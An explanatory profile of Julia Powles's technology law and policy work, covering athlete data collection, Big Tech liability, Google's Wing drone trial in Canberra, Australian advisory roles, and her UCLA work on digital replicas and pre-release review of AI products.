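The sports project produced the lab's first major publication, in April 2022. Powles and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, chaired a group of 12 that included sports scientists, lawyers and former elite athletes. Clubs were using wearable sensors, cameras and apps to track players around the clock. The Canberra Times reported that the information covered sleep, heart rate, nutrition and menstruation. Powles and Walsh (2022) explained in *Has the monitoring of professional athletes' intimate information gone too far?* that much of it then passed through a chain of outside companies that was hard for anyone to follow.

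The group concluded in the Australian Academy of Science's *Getting ahead of the game* that Australian sports were collecting more personal information than they could meaningfully use. Collection had grown faster than the scientific evidence that it helped players, and the number of businesses interested in the data had made collection riskier for players. Clubs had little reason to stop, because they noticed no downside to collecting more and could hope to find a use for the data later with machine learning. "Many sports currently have more data than they can demonstrate is useful," Walsh said in the Academy's *Professional athletes subjected to unjustified collection of personal data* (2022).

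Powles and Hodson made a similar argument about DeepMind, where a narrow purpose was used to justify a very large transfer of records. It is arguably harder to answer in sport, because a hospital needs some record of every patient, but a football club has no comparable need to know how a player slept. It is also hard for players to refuse data requests from the people who pick the team.

The group wanted legal, organisational and ethical limits on the data sports collect. The Australian Institute of Sport's *Athlete centric governance of technology and athlete information* later cited the group's paper for the point that data collection had outpaced oversight. So the paper reached the government agency responsible for elite sport, although the citation doesn't show whether any club now collects less.

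### Corporate culpability

In 2023 Powles contributed a chapter, *The Corporate Culpability of Big Tech*, to *The Culpable Corporate Mind*, a book edited by the legal scholar Elise Bant. The book addresses an old legal problem, which is that many kinds of wrongdoing depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, but a company has no mind of its own. Courts have traditionally looked for a senior person whose state of mind can count as the company's. This works for a small firm, but in a very large one the relevant knowledge may be spread across hundreds of employees, none of whom knows enough to be guilty. Bant proposes inferring a company's intentions from the systems it sets up and keeps running.

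Powles was interested in what Stanford's profile calls the "paradox of Big Tech's small liabilities for systemic misconduct", and she concentrated on Uber and Facebook. In July 2023, for example, the Federal Court of Australia ordered two Meta subsidiaries to pay A$20 million, less than Meta earned in an average hour that year. The subsidiaries had promoted a free app, Onavo Protect, as a way to keep personal data safe, while Meta used data from the app for commercial research.

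Small penalties are also a problem with banks and mining companies, and a company's size makes a guilty mind hard to find, whatever the company sells. This fits poorly with the lab's view that technology companies operate in a "state of exception". If they escape liability in the same way as other big companies, the remedy may be a better law of corporate fault for all companies, and Bant's approach would apply equally to banks.

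### Google's drones in Canberra

The lab's most detailed investigation was of Wing, a drone delivery company and, like Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google. From July 2018 to February 2019, Wing ran its first trial in a residential suburb, Bonython, in the south of Canberra. It delivered coffee, snacks and small pharmacy items to 164 households or individuals who had signed up as testers, while about 4,000 residents lived under the flights.

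*Resisting technological inevitability* (Zenz and Powles, 2024) reconstructed what happened from evidence to a parliamentary inquiry and 1,119 pages of government documents that residents had obtained under freedom of information law. Anna Zenz, the lead author, was a researcher at the lab.

They argue that Wing got its way by making delivery drones seem inevitable. The company and its supporters sometimes said that cities without drones would be left behind, and sometimes that drones would bring growth and prestige. At other times they treated the matter as settled. "The question now is not if drones will be a part of our future," Wing wrote, but how to manage them. Officials and residents who believe drones are inevitable see no point in opposing them.

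The documents are damaging to the government of the Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which runs Canberra. In January 2018 its planning officials listed 15 risks, including noise, privacy and harm to wildlife, and accepted that several were the territory's responsibility. By August the government was planning a "light touch" law. In February 2019 it told the inquiry that its only role was to license land to Wing. It also described the wildlife research that Wing had commissioned, but left out that its own ecologists had found the research insufficient as a basis for the trial. It relied on Wing's measurements of noise.

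The federal regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, had exempted Wing from rules against flying near people and beyond the operator's sight. Its powers covered safety, and both it and Wing said the trial had no reportable safety incidents. Residents described dropped packages and unplanned landings. The ACT government referred one resident to the authority to complain about noise. Six weeks later, the authority replied that it did not handle noise and sent the complaint back to the ACT government.

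Wing argued that drones would save people time and money and take cars off the road, reducing congestion, accidents and emissions. The ACT government relied on a Wing-funded forecast of the benefits. Zenz and Powles pointed out that the forecast put food delivery at A$0.26 billion over 20 years, against A$5.5 billion for military and industrial drones, so most of the forecast gains came from uses other than food delivery. They also noted that nobody had tested how many car journeys the drones replaced.

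Residents formed Bonython Against Drones within a month of the launch, collected 1,043 signatures, and said that 80% of the people they had spoken to opposed the trial. Wing told the inquiry that only 40% of its feedback was negative. Zenz and Powles preferred the residents' figure because it came from going door to door instead of waiting for complaints. But the people going door to door were campaigners with a petition, so neither figure reliably measures opinion in Bonython.

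The campaign prompted the parliamentary inquiry, which made modest recommendations in July 2019. The main one was for an independent study of the effects on wildlife, which had still not appeared when Zenz and Powles wrote five years later. A retired aviation lawyer in the group had more success with the federal infrastructure department. The group argued that the department was wrong to treat drones as exempt from its aircraft noise regulations, and it changed its position and reviewed the rules.

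It is less clear that the residents drove Wing out of Canberra, as Zenz and Powles suggest. Wing opened a commercial service in the city's north in April 2019 and ran it for more than four years. When it left in 2023, it said it was moving its drones to shopping centres and had not found a suitable one in Canberra. By then it had expanded in Queensland, where the city of Logan received over half of the roughly 100,000 deliveries Wing made worldwide in 2021. In June 2025 Walmart announced plans for Wing to deliver from another 100 of its American stores.

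Zenz and Powles argue that a single community's resistance disproves inevitability. It does disprove the claim that every place must accept drones, but a company can lose one suburb and still build the business it wanted. Their explanation of the government's behaviour is also hard to test. Officials who wanted the investment and feared embarrassment at the inquiry would have acted much the same way without believing that drones were inevitable. The documents do establish that the government knew about the risks before the trial and then gave up responsibility for them.

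John Naughton praised the paper as "striking" in his August 2024 Observer column, *What opposition to delivery drones shows about big tech*. He was a friendly reader because he had been part of the Tech Impact Network.

### Advising governments

Powles was also advising Australian governments during these years. Her UWA profile lists these appointments, among others:

| Body | Years | What followed |
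|---|---|---|
| National Robotics Strategy Advisory Committee | 2022–24 | The federal government published the strategy in May 2024 |
| Expert panel for a federal parliamentary inquiry into generative AI in education | 2023–24 | The committee published *Study Buddy or Influencer* in 2024, with 25 recommendations |
| Steering committee on privacy and information sharing, Western Australia | 2023–25 | The state passed a privacy law for its public agencies in late 2024 |
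| Federal Copyright and AI Reference Group | 2024–25 | In October 2025 the government ruled out letting AI developers train on copyright works without permission |

She also sat on the National AI Centre's think tank on responsible AI from 2022 to 2024. None of these results can safely be credited to her, because committees rarely publish who argued for what, and musicians, writers and publishers were pressing the government hard on copyright. Her position was probably strongest on the Western Australian committee, which was preparing agencies for the state's first general privacy law. According to the company directors' profile, she was the committee's only member from outside government. She also chaired a network of the state's five universities on the same reforms.

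The copyright group brought technology companies together with the creative industries, which made it rather like the "multi-stakeholder" bodies that Powles had dismissed in New York as a diversion. Unlike the Partnership on AI, which could only ask its members to act responsibly, the group advised a government that could legislate. Powles gave up her seat on the group and the directorship of the lab in 2025, the year she moved to UCLA.

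## UCLA since 2025

On 27 May 2025 UCLA announced that Powles would become executive director of its Institute for Technology, Law and Policy (ITLP), after a worldwide search. She also became tech policy lead for DataX, a university-wide data programme. She said in UCLA Law's *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025) that she wanted to create a "Southern Californian counterweight in tech policy", presumably to Silicon Valley.

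ITLP researches how law should deal with new technologies, runs a practical course for law students and hosts talks. It opened in January 2020 with $10.25 million for its first five years. The money came from the Charles Koch Foundation, the Anthony & Jeanne Pritzker Family Foundation, the Troesh Family Foundation and the philanthropist Brad Jones, according to UCLA Law's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (2020). Oruganti (2020) reported in *New institute explores implications of modern technology on public policy* that one early plan was to study whether algorithms help judges pass fair sentences. The faculty co-directors are now John Villasenor, an electrical engineer who was one of the first two directors, and Mark McKenna, a law professor.

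The Koch share was $4 million, according to the Charles Koch Foundation's *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020). Charles Koch, an industrialist, has spent decades funding opposition to government regulation, which makes him an unlikely early patron of the institute Powles now runs. But the foundation published the grant agreement, and the five-year grant should have ended around the time she arrived.

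DataX began in September 2021 with $10 million from UCLA over three years to hire faculty, design courses and support graduate research, according to *DataX initiative focuses on improving data science literacy among students* (Oruganti, 2021). It covers basic data science, applications and creative projects, and "data justice", the social and ethical side of using data. According to UCLA DataX, the faculty director for data justice is Safiya Noble, whose UCLA centre had a grant from Minderoo in 2020. Andrew Selbst, who wrote with Powles about the right to explanation, is now a UCLA law professor and one of the faculty listed by the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy.

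### A paper for AI researchers

Powles's first publication after the announcement came from her time in Perth. In July 2025 she and three scientists from Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, presented a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. A position paper argues for a view and need not report new results.

Much machine learning research aims to improve general methods, which researchers compare on standard tests of accuracy. David Rolnick and colleagues argued in 2024 that work that starts from a real use, such as predicting crop yields, deserved more credit. In *We Need Responsible, Application-Driven AI Research* (2025), Hartman, Ong and colleagues agreed, but said that such work would achieve little for science or society unless researchers also answered to the people it affected. They thought the movement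 for "responsible AI" was too vague to ensure this, because it had no stable definition and didn't specify who was responsible, for what, or to whom.

One of their reasons, drawn from the study of Wing's drones in Canberra, was that researchers who assume people will adopt a technology anyway have little cause to ask them what they need. Another was that experts tend to define a problem so that their own methods can solve it, and leave out the politics. In agriculture, for example, a system built without regard to the history of the land could make it easier for others to dispossess small farmers. The paper also draws a legal comparison with food, medicines and gene technology, which need testing both before and after they reach the market: "there is no reason why applied AI should be any different".

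Hartman and colleagues proposed three stages. A project would first bring in specialists from the relevant field and the people the system will affect. The team would then work out which laws and professional codes already apply, examine its own assumptions, including whether AI is the right tool, and choose measures of success that suit the task. In the last stage, the team would test the system in controlled digital settings, check whether it still works as conditions change, and train other researchers to carry on. They rejected a simple checklist because it would leave out the context they wanted researchers to study. They also argued that releasing the software openly would not be enough, partly because a few companies would still dominate the industry.

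Hartman and colleagues had more trouble with the objection that general AI will make this tailored work unnecessary. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in 2019 that methods using huge computing power have kept beating those that rely on human expertise. Hartman and colleagues replied that very large models are hard to understand, and that any defect in one carries over to every product built on it. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that their approach produces better systems, and they describe no project that went through all three stages.

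The proposal also shares a fault with the responsible AI they criticised. It asks researchers to listen to communities but gives no one outside the team the power to stop a project, a power Powles and Nissenbaum had thought essential in 2018.

### Digital replicas

Powles's most concrete work at UCLA so far has been in the Information Policy Lab, a weekly class in which law students spend a semester on a real policy problem. Earlier classes covered the news media, virtual reality and data privacy. The spring 2026 class worked on digital replicas, which are AI-made imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. Off-the-shelf software can now make one from a few seconds of audio or video.

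Powles taught the class with Melodi Dinçer, a lawyer at Tech Justice Law, which brought the first wrongful death lawsuit over a chatbot, according to UCLA Law's *Melodi Dincer*. They asked whether the law adequately protects people against unauthorised replicas of themselves, and whether that protection works in practice. The students looked at the effects on people from schoolchildren to public figures, particularly women and girls. The institute's partners included Tech Justice Law, the Consumer Federation of America, the Center for Humane Technology and the National Association of Voice Actors, according to UCLA Law's *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution*.

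In the United States, legal protection against digital replicas depends heavily on where a person lives. Some states' laws do not cover simulated voices, some do not protect everyone, and some do not cover noncommercial uses such as deepfake pornography, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Digital Replica Report*. Congress partly addressed noncommercial uses in May 2025 by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

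California has concentrated on performers. A 2024 law, AB 2602, prevents a contract from letting a replica do work that a performer would otherwise have done in person if the clause is vague about the uses and the performer had no lawyer or union, according to JD Supra's *Comparing California’s AI-Likeness Bills with the Federal NO FAKES Act of 2024*. An actor with a lawyer can apparently still sign a vague clause. A companion law, AB 1836, covers replicas of the dead. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored both. Tennessee went further in the same year with a law that also applies to software whose "primary purpose" is to make unauthorised replicas, according to Morrison Foerster's *Digital Avatars Deep Dive Series*. A general-purpose voice or image generator would probably not meet that test.

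The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES Act, which members of Congress introduced for the fourth time in May 2026. According to CMS, it would give every individual a property right in their voice and likeness, which they could license to others. People and companies that made or distributed an unauthorised replica would be liable, according to *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. In *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman argued that the 2025 version served record labels, film companies and technology companies better than the people being replicated.

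Dinçer's organisation, Tech Justice Law, proposes a different kind of right in *My Likeness, My Right* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. The bill protects a person's dignity and does not create a right that can be sold. It covers everyone, famous or not, and lets them sue developers whose technology facilitates replicas made without consent, with exceptions for parody, satire and news. Legislators introduced an earlier version in Georgia and Minnesota in 2025 and the current one in Kansas in 2026.

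The difference matters most to people whose likeness has no market value. A teenager whose classmates pass round a fake video has lost no income, and a right to license her face is of little use to her. A working actor may want to sell a replica, but can come under pressure to sell it cheaply. Under the dignity approach, it is hard to decide when a developer should pay for what a user did with a general tool. The approach is close to Powles's position in the right to be forgotten debate, when she argued that people should have some say in how others see them.

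Tech Justice Law published the model bill on 1 February 2026, so it is not the students' work, and the class does not seem to have published any findings. Tech Policy Press' *UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy* has posts on the subjects of earlier classes, such as virtual reality and data privacy, but in June 2026 none of the latest posts was about replicas. The institute has continued to work on the subject through a Digital Likeness Initiative, which Dinçer directs.

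### Public events and research plans

On 4 March 2026 Powles and Noble held a public conversation with Karen Hao, a journalist who had written a bestselling book about the AI industry. UCLA DataX advertised it in *Empire of AI* (2026) as a discussion of "power, politics, and the future". A month later Powles moderated a panel at a screening of *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary that traces AI's roots to eugenics.

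Critics of the industry spoke at both events, but the institute also has ties to the industry. Its website lists executives from Harvey and Legora, which sell AI tools to lawyers, and UCLA was among the first law schools to form relationships with the two companies. Students there learn to use AI for legal work, and Powles asks whether lawyers will end up as fact-checkers for algorithms.

She has named three areas for future research. The first is how to make information policy more resilient, including privacy, intellectual property, internet governance and cybersecurity. The second is how engineers and lawmakers should respond to AI's demand for energy, which she raised in her 2018 talk in New York. The third, which follows from her work on Toronto and Canberra, is how communities can direct the changes that driverless cars, delivery robots, drones and data centres bring to cities. UCLA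 Law gives no budgets or dates for this research.

### Textbooks and ChatGPT

In UCLA Law's undated feature on AI, Powles disputes the common claim that technology moves too fast for the law. She says that society already knows how to check products before people rely on them, as it does with medicines, cars and food, but has mostly not applied such checks to AI: "We just don't seem to be putting them into practice yet."

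Her example comes from the education leadership of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture. ChatGPT reached millions of students with virtually no review, while a new textbook often has to pass several levels of review before a school can use it. Education has become a regular subject for Powles, who advised the Australian parliament's inquiry into AI in schools. UCLA School of Law also lists her forthcoming chapter, "AI, Education, and World-Building", in an Oxford handbook on generative AI. Brent Mittelstadt, whose reading of the GDPR she attacked in 2017, is one of the book's editors.

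The textbook comparison is fair about the result, but it blurs the difference between products that schools choose and products that students take up themselves. Schools choose textbooks and make pupils use them, whereas students took up ChatGPT after OpenAI released it to the public in November 2022, without waiting for their schools, some of which tried to block it. In that respect it was more like a website, which nobody approves for students. The comparison works better when a school buys an AI product for its classes, but some safeguards did exist for that. California, for instance, has restricted what companies can do with pupils' data from online school services since 2016. Textbook review is also patchy. California's state board reviews books only up to the eighth grade, and university lecturers generally choose their own.

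Her other examples involve different kinds of checks. A drug company needs approval before it sells a new medicine, while American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government steps in later if something is wrong. A rule for AI could follow either model, and the choice would greatly affect how quickly companies release products. UCLA Law says that Powles does not aim to slow innovation, but a system like the one for medicines would slow it.

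A chatbot is also harder to review than a book, because it can answer the same question in different ways and its maker can change it overnight. Approval before release would therefore not be enough, and the 2025 paper's call for testing both before and after release is more convincing than the textbook comparison alone.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR, which predates ChatGPT, to stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT stayed offline in Italy for about a month. This supports Powles's view that regulators already had usable powers, although the authority acted four months after ChatGPT's release.

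Digital replicas fit her argument less well, because many state legislatures had not anticipated that anyone could cheaply copy an ordinary person's voice. But technology only partly explains the gap in protection. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that Bette Midler could sue over a car advertisement in which another singer imitated her. The court limited this protection to well-known singers with distinctive voices, so most people already lacked it before AI could copy their voices.

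New laws have since filled some of the gap. The European Union's AI Act treats software that grades students or decides admissions as high-risk, and requires its makers to show that it complies before they sell it. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them. The Act does not treat a student's ordinary use of a chatbot for homework as high-risk.

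Two California laws took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children to take breaks. Californians now have some safeguards written for AI products, but neither law requires a company to get approval before release, so Powles is still right on the specific point of the textbook comparison.

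She has not yet explained what an approval process for AI would involve. The Information Policy Lab may supply some of the detail in spring 2027, when the whole class will work on AI regulation. According to UCLA Law's *Information Policy Lab*, each group of students will look for a gap in existing policy, mainly in California, then draft a model bill and assess whether it is constitutional. Suggested topics include AI products in schools.
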